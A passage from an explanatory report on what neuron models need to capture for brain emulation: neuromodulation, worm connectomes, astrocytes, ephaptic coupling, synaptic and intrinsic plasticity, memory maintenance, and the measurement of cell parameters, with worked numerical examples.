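Here g₀ is the conductance without the modulator, a is the largest fraction by which the modulator can reduce it, c is the modulator's concentration, and K is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. If a is 0.8, K is 1 micromole per litre and τ is 10 seconds, a jump in concentration from 0 to 3 micromoles per litre reduces the conductance by 38 per cent after 10 seconds and eventually by 60 per cent.

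Experimenters can measure a, K and τ by applying the chemical to a living cell, but measuring the concentration that reaches the cell in a behaving animal is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large-scale tracking of neuromodulators is still sparse and that most brain models leave neuromodulation out. A test in plain salt solution would not reveal this omission, but adding norepinephrine would if the living cell stopped adapting and the model did not.

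### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is the classic example of how modulators affect a circuit. This cluster of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and physiologists worked out its connections decades ago. It produces a fast rhythm of about one cycle per second, which moves food through a filter, and a slower rhythm, which drives the teeth that grind the food.

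If researchers isolate the ganglion from the nerve that supplies its modulators, the fast rhythm slows or stops. Dopamine, serotonin or the peptide proctolin can restart it, but each produces a different version, with its own speed, number of spikes per burst and set of active cells. Under some conditions, neurons leave one rhythm and join the other. These changes take minutes or less and need no new connections, because the modulators alter existing channels and synapses.

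In 2013 Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder reviewed this evidence, along with similar findings in the worm, in *Nature Methods*. They concluded that a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a circuit. It contains many possible circuits, and the modulators present determine which is active. A model with the right wiring that was fitted to only one rhythm would keep producing that rhythm when dopamine arrived.

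Another finding from the crab is somewhat encouraging for modellers. Andrew Swensen and Marder found that six different modulators switch on the same inward current, but in different subsets of the ganglion's neurons. A model can therefore use one equation for that current and a list of which cells respond to which modulator. Researchers still have to measure the strength of the response, and crabs with similar rhythms can have quite different numbers of channels.

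### Mapping the worm's neuropeptides

Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release from dense-core vesicles, often away from synapses. They diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell they reach that has a matching receptor. Even the worm C. elegans, which has few neurons, makes more than 300 of these peptides.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, worked out which neurons could signal to each other in this way. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept 92 pairs of genes whose peptides and receptors interacted at low concentrations. They used gene-activity data to find which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and electron microscopy to find where those neurons' fibres run. They counted two neurons as connected if one made a peptide,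 the other made its receptor, and their fibres ran close enough together.

The team checked where the receptors were to choose a limit on how far peptide signals could travel. For 21 of the 23 receptors checked, at least one neuron had the receptor but touched no neuron that made its peptide. Unless those receptors do nothing, the peptides must travel beyond the nearest cells. The team adopted two limits, the stricter of which allowed signals only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle.

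Even with that limit, 34 per cent of all possible peptide connections were present, compared with 2.5 per cent for chemical synapses and 2.4 per cent for monoamines, the group of modulators that includes dopamine. Only 5 per cent of the peptide connections joined neurons that also had a synapse between them. The two CAN neurons, which the worm needs to survive, have many peptide connections but no chemical synapses, so a simulation built only from chemical synapses would leave them isolated.

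The map shows only which signals are possible. A neuron may make a peptide but rarely release it, or release too little to affect a distant cell. The map may also be missing connections, since many peptide receptors still have no known partner. To turn it into a model, someone would have to measure how much peptide each neuron releases at different firing rates, how far the peptide spreads and how quickly enzymes break it down. The model could be fairly compact, because it could track the local concentration of each peptide instead of simulating about 31,000 separate connections.

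### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, which it usually does when a neuron becomes active. In 113 immobilised worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to half a second, and recorded the responses of the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response, including pairs in which the signal travelled through other neurons.

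The researchers compared the responses with a simulation that took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning the simulation did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

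To test whether signals outside the synapse explained the difference, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release dense-core vesicles normally. Fewer pairs of neurons were connected in these worms, and their responses were closer to the simulation's predictions. In 53 pairs, there was a reliable response in normal worms but none in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate only outside synapses.

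For example, activating the neuron RID caused strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. None of them receives a direct synapse from RID, but all have receptors for its peptides, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

However, the simulation still fitted the mutants poorly, so peptides account for only part of the disagreement. The rest may come from wrong assumptions about timing, from plasticity, or from using worms that crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed even before the researchers immobilised them. The study is strong evidence that a wiring diagram plus standard assumptions cannot predict how signals spread, but it doesn't show that better measurements of the same connections would also fail.

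The signals were also unexpectedly fast. Responses that depended on dense-core vesicles were about as fast as the others, and some began in less than a second. Randi and colleagues suggest that this may be true only in small animals. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A peptide diffusing at a plausible rate would take about 0.2 seconds to travel 10 micrometres but 17 seconds to travel 100.

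Modellers can now test a simulated worm by activating its neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for a small group of neurons that control movement.

### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are glial cells that surround synapses. A single human astrocyte can reach up to 2 million synapses (Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026)). Most neuron models include astrocytes only implicitly. For example, astrocytes remove excess potassium from the fluid around neurons, so a model with a constant potassium equilibrium potential assumes that they do this perfectly. If potassium outside the cell rose from 5 to 8 millimoles per litre, this potential would shift from −89 to −76 millivolts, and the neuron would be easier to excite.

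Neuroscientists argued for decades about whether astrocytes also send signals that change how neurons behave. In May 2025 *Science* published three studies, in fish, mice and flies, that give strong evidence that astrocytes sometimes do.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studied zebrafish larvae trying to swim against a simulated current. When the researchers stopped the display from responding to the fish's movements, the fish swam harder at first, then gave up for tens of seconds. Norepinephrine drove both reactions. The drug prazosin, which stops norepinephrine from raising calcium in the fish's astrocyte-like cells, made the fish less likely to give up but did not change the initial burst of effort.

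The astrocyte-like cells release ATP. Enzymes outside the cell convert it into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. Fish gave up sooner when the researchers used light to release extra ATP. Fish given caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, were less likely to give up.

The mouse study, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024; first released as a preprint), tested which cells norepinephrine acts on when it weakens synapses in slices of hippocampus. Deleting the relevant receptor from nearly 90 per cent of the neurons made no difference, but deleting it from astrocytes abolished the effect. Suppressing the astrocytes' calcium response instead left about a fifth of the effect. The researchers attribute this to incomplete suppression, though they acknowledge that norepinephrine might also act directly on neurons.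 The receptor deletions favour the first explanation. But the study covers one effect at one type of synapse, and norepinephrine can still change a neuron's potassium currents directly.

Because norepinephrine acts on these synapses through astrocytes, a model based on its affinity for the receptor can get the size of the effect wrong. Norepinephrine binds to the receptor with an affinity of about 0.28 micromoles per litre, but it had half its maximum effect on the synapses at 3.5 micromoles per litre. If K in the formula above is set to the receptor's affinity, the formula predicts 78 per cent of the maximum effect at 1 micromole per litre, when the real figure is about 22 per cent.

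Norepinephrine weakened these synapses by lowering the release probability, so a modeller could reduce U in the Tsodyks-Markram model. If U falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at a synapse with no facilitation, the response to the first spike shrinks by 20 per cent, but the response to a second spike that arrives before any transmitter recovers shrinks by only 4 per cent.

The fly study found that one modulator can control how astrocytes respond to others (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*). According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, astrocytes in the nerve cords of fly larvae did not respond to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA until the researchers added the fly's equivalent of norepinephrine. The astrocytes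 then put more dopamine receptors on their surface. Here their activity excited neurons, whereas in the fish and mouse studies it suppressed swimming and weakened synapses, so modellers can't use one rule for all astrocytes.

A simple astrocyte model could use the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with a time constant of many seconds. If the time constant is 18 seconds and norepinephrine drives the astrocyte's calcium towards 1.5 times the threshold for releasing ATP, release begins after about 20 seconds, roughly how long the fish kept trying. *Dopamine facilitates the response to glutamatergic inputs in astrocyte cell models* (Bezerra and Roque, 2024) uses a more detailed model that divides the astrocyte into compartments. Glutamate activated only nearby compartments, while dopamine activated all of them.

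Fluorescent sensors for calcium, ATP and adenosine can supply the data for such models. A model fish without this slow signal would probably keep swimming, as the real fish did after researchers disabled the cells with a laser.

A modeller could also leave out the astrocyte and let norepinephrine act on the neurons after a delay. This might work well in ordinary conditions, but it would wrongly predict that the effect survives when someone removes the receptor from astrocytes.

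### Electric fields

Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields they produce, which is called ephaptic coupling. Current leaving a neuron flows through the surrounding fluid and slightly changes the voltage there, which alters the membrane potential of neighbouring cells. In the cortex, the voltages outside neurons are generally around 0.1 millivolts, so many researchers regard the effect as negligible, according to *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays*.

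*Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (Anastassiou, Perin, Markram and colleagues, 2011) measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. The researchers blocked the synapses and applied fields similar to natural ones while recording inside and outside the same cell. The fields changed the membrane potential by less than 0.5 millivolts. When the neurons were already firing, the fields changed the timing of their spikes but not the number. At one cycle per second, the alignment between spikes and field was 0.05 for the weakest field and 0.15 for the strongest, on a scale from 0 (spikes unrelated to the field) to 1 (every spike at the same point in the field's cycle). At 30 cycles per second, the field had to be several times stronger to have a detectable effect.

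A small effect on each neuron can add up if it reaches many connected neurons at once. The review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* describes experiments in slices of ferret cortex in which fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up a slow rhythm. Natural fields can reach about 1 to 2 volts per metre in the hippocampus and cortex during some rhythms, according to *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms*. That study applied currents to people's scalps and found no effect on their sleep rhythms, but the fields it measured inside the brain reached only 0.16 volts per metre, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of natural fields.

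Coupling can be stronger between cells that are packed closely together. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* (Fakharian, Taeckens and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from Purkinje cells, which are large neurons of the cerebellum, in marmosets. A spike in one Purkinje cell raised the firing rate of some of its neighbours by about 26 spikes per second half a millisecond later. If the increase lasted a full millisecond, each of those neighbours would fire about one extra spike for every 40 spikes in the first cell. Yong reports in *Neurons Talk Without Synapses* that the field from one neuron in a fly's antenna can silence its neighbour.

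Including a field in a model adds a term to the cable equation for the voltage outside the cell, V_e:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² + λ² ∂²V_e/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

In a straight, uniform branch, a field of constant strength makes the new term zero everywhere except at the ends, so the shape and direction of a neuron's branches affect its response. The modeller also needs to know where the neighbouring cells are and how well the tissue around them conducts. The usual models calculate the field and the membrane potential separately, so they ignore how each affects the other. Jæger and Tveito (2026) solve for both together in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*.

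A model without electric fields would mainly get the timing between neurons wrong. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* found that removing this electric coupling from simulated axons made spikes in different axons less synchronised but left the intervals between spikes in each axon largely similar. Testing one axon at a time could easily miss the difference.

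### Are these signals cheap to model?

Stephen Larson, who co-founded the worm simulation project OpenWorm, doubts that modellers can safely ignore such signals. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he cites Marder's work as evidence that modulation can change a circuit's entire input-output relationship. He thinks anything that influences the membrane potential could be relevant, and that the burden of proof is on those who want to simplify.

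Joseph Carlsmith, who interviewed Larson for a report on the brain's computing power, took the more optimistic view that slow, widely spread signals probably add little to the computation a model needs. The arithmetic supports this. A modulator with 100 distinguishable concentrations that changed every ten seconds could carry at most 0.7 bits per second, while a neuron that fires ten times a second with millisecond precision can carry about 80. If a model neuron had 100 modulated conductances, updating each one ten times a second, with ten operations per update, would take 10,000 operations per second, a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a simple spiking neuron.

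This is a good answer to the claim that modulators make emulation require too much computation, but it relies on the signals being slow and widespread, and some are not. The worm's monoamines fit that description fairly well. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found that a few hub neurons broadcast them to many others. The worm's peptides fit less well. Only 23 of the 92 peptide-receptor networks had a few neurons broadcasting to many, and most of the 92 linked restricted groups of cells. Some peptide signals also arrived within a second, and electric fields act within a millisecond.

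A signal that carries little information can still have a large effect. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that destroying a group of norepinephrine neurons in zebrafish almost eliminated the effect of low oxygen on fast activity across the brain, but changed that activity less when oxygen was normal. A model without norepinephrine might therefore predict brain activity well at normal oxygen levels but fail to do so when oxygen is low.

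The biggest gap in the optimistic argument is that a signal can take little computation to simulate but a great many experiments to measure. If ten modulators act independently, an experimenter can test a neuron without any of them and then with each in turn, which takes 11 experiments. If they change one another's effects, there are 1,024 combinations to test, even with only one dose of each. Such interactions occur in the fly astrocytes, which respond to dopamine only after a different modulator has reached them. Nobody knows how common these interactions are, or how accurately a model has to reproduce them.

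## Modelling how neurons change with experience

A model with fixed parameters keeps responding as the neuron did when it was measured, so it can become inaccurate within a day as the neuron changes. The effects of a neuromodulator usually fade within minutes, but learning leaves changes that last for days or years. Some synapses strengthen, others weaken or disappear, and the whole cell may become easier to excite.

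Such an error can be hard to notice. A neuron has around 10,000 synapses, and only a few per cent of them become stronger, according to Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick*. Suppose 300 synapses become 50 per cent stronger. If input arrives at random all over the cell, total excitation rises by only 1.5 per cent. But if those 300 are active together because they carry the pattern the animal has learned, excitation is 50 per cent larger, and the living cell may fire when the copy does not.

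### Long-term potentiation

Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described the best-studied of these changes in 1973. They stimulated a bundle of axons in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with short trains of rapid pulses. Afterwards, the response to a single pulse stayed larger for hours. Physiologists call this long-term potentiation (LTP).

At most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus and cortex, long-term potentiation (LTP) starts at the NMDA receptors. When glutamate arrives, calcium flows in through these receptors if the dendrite's voltage is already high enough to expel the magnesium ions that block their channels. Calcium activates CaMKII, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins). Within minutes the synapse gains AMPA receptors. Some drift in from the surrounding membrane and stay, while others arrive in vesicles that fuse with the membrane. The next release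 of glutamate opens more channels and produces a larger current. The spine also swells. A smaller but longer rise in calcium causes long-term depression, in which the synapse loses AMPA receptors.

These steps are well established. In the synapse model, LTP mostly means a larger maximum AMPA conductance, although at some synapses the release probability rises instead. It is much harder to predict when the conductance will change, by how much and for how long.

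Changes at a synapse are hard to model partly because they can depend on events elsewhere in the cell. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris weakly stimulated one set of synapses, which normally strengthens them, but the effect fades within a few hours. The strengthening lasted if they had strongly stimulated a different set on the same neurons shortly before. They proposed that stimulation leaves a temporary tag on a synapse, and that the tag captures proteins made in response to the stronger input.

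### The spike-timing rule

In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured how the timing of spikes affects a synapse. They used cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus and made two connected cells fire a few milliseconds apart, 60 times, once a second. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired shortly after. Modellers usually describe this with two exponential curves:

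Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Δw is the fractional change in strength after all the pairings, and Δt is the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's. In a common fit to these data, A₊ is 0.78, A₋ is 0.27, τ₊ is 17 milliseconds and τ₋ is 34 milliseconds. With these values, a synapse becomes 43 per cent stronger if the sending cell always fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and 20 per cent weaker if it always fires 10 milliseconds after.

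NMDA receptors explain much of this. The receiving cell's spike travels back into its dendrites and lifts the receptors' magnesium block, so a lot of calcium enters if glutamate has already bound.

The rule is convenient, but it describes one experiment better than neurons in general. Bi and Poo found that synapses that were already strong strengthened little, and that the rule did not apply when the receiving cell was inhibitory. A more serious problem is that the rule depends on the calcium level. In 2020 Yanis Inglebert and colleagues repeated such experiments in hippocampal slices with less calcium in the surrounding fluid, as in a living brain. At 1.3 or 1.5 millimoles per litre, pairs of single spikes had no effect, and at 1.8 they only weakened the synapse. Synapses did strengthen when the cells fired in bursts or at high rates.

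Calcium-based models handle these results better. In a version that Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel published in 2012, a synapse weakens while calcium in the spine is above one threshold and strengthens while it is above a higher one. Above the higher threshold both processes run, but strengthening is faster. The timing window results from the calcium that each pair of spikes lets in, so the modeller doesn't have to assume one, and it changes with the calcium outside the cell. But this requires a good model of the voltage and calcium at each spine.

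### Plasticity over seconds

An animal often has to link events that are seconds apart, but the exponential curves above give almost no change for a gap of one second.

Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported a rule that covers such gaps in 2017. They recorded from mice running on a treadmill, in a part of the hippocampus where many neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. A single plateau potential, a large calcium-driven rise in voltage in the dendrites, could turn a silent neuron into a place cell that fired on later laps near where the plateau had occurred. Synapses that had been active seconds before or after the plateau had strengthened, even though the neuron was not firing when their input arrived. In brain slices, five pairings of weak input with a plateau also greatly strengthened the synapses.

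This is called behavioural timescale plasticity. The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that it needs neither repetition nor simultaneous activity in the two cells. The plateau seems to act as an instruction to store recent input. A plateau is more likely when inhibition is low, input is strong and neuromodulators permit it, for example when an animal explores somewhere new.

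A modeller can reproduce the effect with a trace, a variable that rises when a synapse is active and then decays. A plateau strengthens each synapse in proportion to its remaining trace. If the trace has a time constant of 1.3 seconds, a synapse that was active two seconds before the plateau still has 21 per cent of its trace. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres in those two seconds, so the stored pattern includes places well before the one where the plateau occurred. The model also needs a decaying trace of the plateau itself to strengthen inputs that arrive afterwards. It is not yet clear which molecules hold these traces.

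### Different rules in different dendrites

In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that one neuron can follow several plasticity rules at once. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever after a tone to get water. The researchers repeatedly imaged pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex, using one fluorescent sensor for glutamate arriving at individual synapses and another for calcium in the receiving neuron. This let them compare each synapse's input with that of its neighbours and with the neuron's spikes.

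On the apical dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses. On the basal dendrites, close to the cell body, they tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. Most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training. A simple way to write the two rules is:

Basal: Δw_i = η x_i y,  Apical: Δw_i = η x_i Σ K(d_ij) x_j

x_i is the activity of synapse i, y is the neuron's firing, and η sets the speed of learning. K decreases as the distance d_ij between synapse i and a neighbouring synapse j increases. If the neuron cannot fire, y is zero, so basal synapses stop strengthening but apical ones continue to strengthen. The researchers saw this when they suppressed spikes in some neurons. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because they changed the supposed cause and kept the rest of the training the same.

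The glutamate sensor detects the release of transmitter but does not directly measure how strongly the receiving cell responds, as *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* explains. The result also covers only one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain, though work on other cells is consistent with it. In layer 5 pyramidal neurons, *A Novel Form of Local Plasticity in Tuft Dendrites* (2016) reported that slow stimulation of the uppermost apical branches, without any paired spikes, strengthened their responses for about 86 minutes but had no such effect on basal dendrites. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (2022), Godenzini, Shai and Palmer trained mice to fear a sound and found larger calcium responses to sounds in the upper apical branches but not in the basal ones.

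The 2025 result may be less drastic for modellers than it sounds in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, which presents it as a fundamental change in how scientists understand learning. In *Unifying Long-Term Plasticity Rules for Excitatory Synapses by Modeling Dendrites*, Ebner, Clopath and colleagues (2019) gave every synapse on a model pyramidal neuron the same plasticity mechanisms. Because voltage signals reach different parts of the dendrites differently, the model reproduced several experiments that had seemed to contradict one another. The apical and basal rules might likewise come from the same chemistry under different local conditions, in which case a good dendrite model with one rule would be enough. Wright and Komiyama say in their essay *Thanks for the memories* that they don't know exactly why or how the rules differ.

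### Changes in excitability and wiring

Learning can also change a neuron's ion channels, which is known as intrinsic plasticity. In the integrate-and-fire example from the section on the spike, a current that raised the voltage by 14 millivolts fell short of the 15-millivolt threshold. If the cell loses some potassium channels, raising its membrane resistance by 10 per cent, the same current raises the voltage by 15.4 millivolts, and the neuron fires about 12 times a second without any change to its synapses.

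These changes can be local. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes how LTP in the hippocampus comes with higher excitability in the nearby stretch of dendrite, which can make dendritic spikes easier to trigger. The changes can also be temporary. In 1996 James Moyer, John Disterhoft and colleagues found that hippocampal neurons became more excitable after rabbits learned to blink in response to a tone. The effect was gone within about a week, though the rabbits still remembered the response, so the higher excitability probably helped to form the memory but did not store it.

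The wiring changes too. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* reports that higher-resolution microscopy has shown about 40 per cent of the spines on some hippocampal neurons turning over within four days. At that rate, only 2 per cent of the original spines would remain after 30 days if all were equally likely to disappear, but some last much longer than others. Spines in the cortex are generally more stable. Axons also change. *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning* followed their boutons in 17 mice that learned to push a lever over about two weeks. A wiring diagram therefore goes out of date, and a model that has to run for weeks needs rules for adding and removing synapses.

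### How a memory outlasts its molecules

The proteins that strengthen a synapse last for hours or days, but memories can last for decades. If a protein survives for three days on average and is equally likely to break down at any time, about one molecule in 22,000 is left after 30 days. In the 1980s Francis Crick and John Lisman independently proposed that a group of molecules could preserve a state for longer than any one molecule lasts, if the older molecules keep activating or recruiting new ones.

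CaMKII was the leading candidate for many years. It forms clusters of 12 or so units that can activate one another and stay active after the calcium has gone. But in individual spines most of this activity fades within about a minute. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMKII as crucial for starting LTP and another kinase, PKMζ, as responsible for maintaining it. PKMζ lacks the section that switches related enzymes off, so it is active for as long as it exists. Strong input makes a neuron produce more of it.

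The extra PKMζ still has to act only at the right synapses. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, found that KIBRA, a protein that binds PKMζ, anchors it there. They strengthened one set of synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus, waited three hours, and added a drug that prevents the two proteins from binding. The potentiation disappeared and did not return after they washed out the drug. A second set of synapses, which they had not strengthened, did not change. Mice that received the drug a day after learning to avoid part of an arena had forgotten which part when tested two days later. Hsieh and colleagues later erased a four-week-old memory in the same way, with five mice in each group.

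A well-known objection is that mice bred without PKMζ still have hippocampal LTP and can still remember. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues showed in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that a closely related kinase takes over in these mice. When they removed both kinases, LTP lasted only one to two hours, and the mice could learn within a session but did not remember the next day. The drug that blocks KIBRA had no effect on mice without PKMζ, which is good evidence that it works by blocking the interaction between KIBRA and PKMζ.

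Results from another laboratory are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *PKMζ drives spatial memory reconsolidation but not maintenance* (2025), researchers in Brazil trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool. An older PKMζ inhibitor, at a tenth of the usual dose, made the rats forget only if they received it soon after a test swim with the platform removed. PKMζ might therefore be needed to store a memory again after an animal recalls it, but not to maintain it between recalls. The two groups used different species, tasks and drugs, so the dispute is still open.

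It is also uncertain how the complexes survive. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that single pairs of KIBRA and PKMζ would soon separate and break down, whereas groups of three or more pairs could replace lost members. Structure predictions from AlphaFold 3 suggest that such groups can form and that the drug blocks the site where the pairs join. The mouse experiment shows that the memory depends on the two proteins interacting, but not how large the complexes are.

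A modeller may not need the answer. One equation can represent a self-renewing state:

dw/dt = k w (1 − w)(w − θ)

Here w is the strength of the potentiation, from 0 to 1, k sets the speed, and θ is a threshold. If θ is 0.5, a synapse at 0.6 rises to 1 and one at 0.4 falls to 0. A potentiated synapse therefore recovers from a small loss of molecules, but a drug that lowers w below θ erases the potentiation permanently, as in the slices. The equation has only two stable states, whereas Bartol and colleagues estimated that hippocampal synapses have about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse would need 25 such switches, or a different mechanism, to hold that many strengths.

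### Synapses or the cell's interior?

In most of the models so far, synapses store memory. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues provided some of the best evidence that synapses do this in the brain. They trained rats to fear light stimulation of a pathway into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Weakening the synapses in that pathway removed the fear, and strengthening them again restored it.

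Other experiments suggest that synaptic strength is not the whole story:

- In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein production just after the mice had learned to fear a cage. The mice seemed to forget, and the neurons involved lost their extra synaptic strength. But the mice froze when light activated those neurons, which were still preferentially connected to one another.
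- In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained Purkinje cells in ferrets to pause at a set time after direct stimulation of their input fibres. A change in synaptic strength alone does not easily explain the delay, so the timing may be stored inside the cell.
- In 2018 David Glanzman's group injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, whose defensive reflex then lasted longer, as in the trained animals.

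These results are not equally strong evidence. The mouse experiment is still consistent with storage in connections, if the pattern of connections matters as well as their strength. The Purkinje cell results are good evidence for storage inside a neuron, but only of one quantity in one cell type. The RNA experiment involved a general increase in sensitivity, which carries much less information than a memory of a place or face. Glanzman also co-wrote the review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), which concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, although the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses.

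Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 came from the lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Most (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than "molecular or subcellular details". Fewer (45.6 per cent) agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The most common answer to a question about what else might be necessary was recordings of changing neural activity (46.5 per cent).

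The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain, together with general data on its species' neurons, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's memories. The median rose to 62 per cent with recordings from the same animal before its death. The median date for emulating a worm was 2045. These figures are opinions, and only 12.1 per cent of the memory researchers and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded. Respondents were also divided on whether a preserved brain would retain readable memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the estimates clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

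Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that memories do not depend on continuous brain activity, since people keep long-term memories after operations in which deep cooling stops it. But spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the neurons are rewarmed, so something other than the spine must mark its position. If that is a protein or a chemical change inside the cell, anyone building an emulation may need to measure it, and a wiring diagram alone would not show it.

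### Copying the state and copying the rules

To reproduce a neuron's behaviour now, modellers need its current synaptic strengths, channels and connections, and to reproduce its behaviour next week they also need the rules by which these change. They understand the current state better than the rules. They know how synaptic strengths and channels affect a neuron's response, though they can't yet measure them all in one cell. They also know many of the molecules involved in change and several conditions that cause it, but no rule has been shown to predict how all the synapses on one neuron will change in a living animal.

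The rules also need state variables besides synaptic strength. A tagged synapse and an untagged one can produce the same current now but have different strengths tomorrow, so a snapshot that records only strength cannot distinguish them.

Errors in a model's rules for changing synapses can build up. If an error strengthens a synapse by an extra 2 per cent every hour, compounding, the synapse is 61 per cent too strong after a day. Stronger excitatory synapses also make the neuron fire more, which can strengthen them further. Living neurons have ways to limit this. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured cortical neurons for two days and found that their excitatory synapses had all strengthened by roughly the same factor. A model that learns needs a similar correction that acts at a realistic speed.

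Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation needs plasticity rules. The answer depends on how long the emulation has to run. For a test lasting seconds or a few minutes, a modeller can often leave out lasting plasticity, keep short-term depression and facilitation, and check that the living cell hasn't changed by the end. Current whole-brain models of the fly are of this kind and do not learn. For a few hours of activity in a well-studied cell, such as a hippocampal pyramidal neuron, a modeller can add a calcium-based rule and a trace for plateau potentials, then test them on stimulation patterns not used in the fitting. Nobody can yet do this reliably for days of natural experience.

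## Finding the parameters of a particular neuron

The equations in the previous sections all have parameters, and most of the worked examples used values from typical cells. Emulating a particular neuron requires that neuron's own values. A modeller may know exactly how a type of potassium channel opens and closes, but not whether the cell has a thousand of them or ten thousand, or how many are in its dendrites. The number of unknowns depends on the model. In the modelling competitions described in *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012), the simplest entries had five parameters and the most detailed had close to a hundred.

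### What a modeller has to measure

Most of the electrical data come from the patch clamp, which was developed from Neher and Sakmann's pipette. The experimenter breaks the membrane under the pipette's tip, which connects an electrode to the inside of the cell. The electrode can then inject current and record the voltage, or act as a voltage clamp.

| What to set | Usual measurement | What stays uncertain |
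|---|---|---|
| Shape | Dye filling and tracing, or electron microscopy | Diameters of the thinnest branches |
| Capacitance, leak and internal resistivity | Small current steps through a patch electrode | Values far from the electrode |
| How each channel type opens and closes | Voltage clamp, often in other cells or species | Whether this cell's channels behave the same way |
| Number of channels of each type | Voltage clamp with blocking drugs, helped by gene expression | Numbers in each part of the dendrites |
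| Synaptic strengths | Recordings from connected pairs, glutamate uncaging, synapse size | Values at most of the cell's thousands of synapses |

The main difficulty is the number of channels. To isolate one current, experimenters usually block the others with drugs. Many of these drugs do not wash out completely, so researchers tend to measure different conductances in different cells, as Saska and Nowotny (2016) explain in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*. The voltage clamp also controls the voltage only near the electrode, which distorts measurements of currents from distant dendrites.

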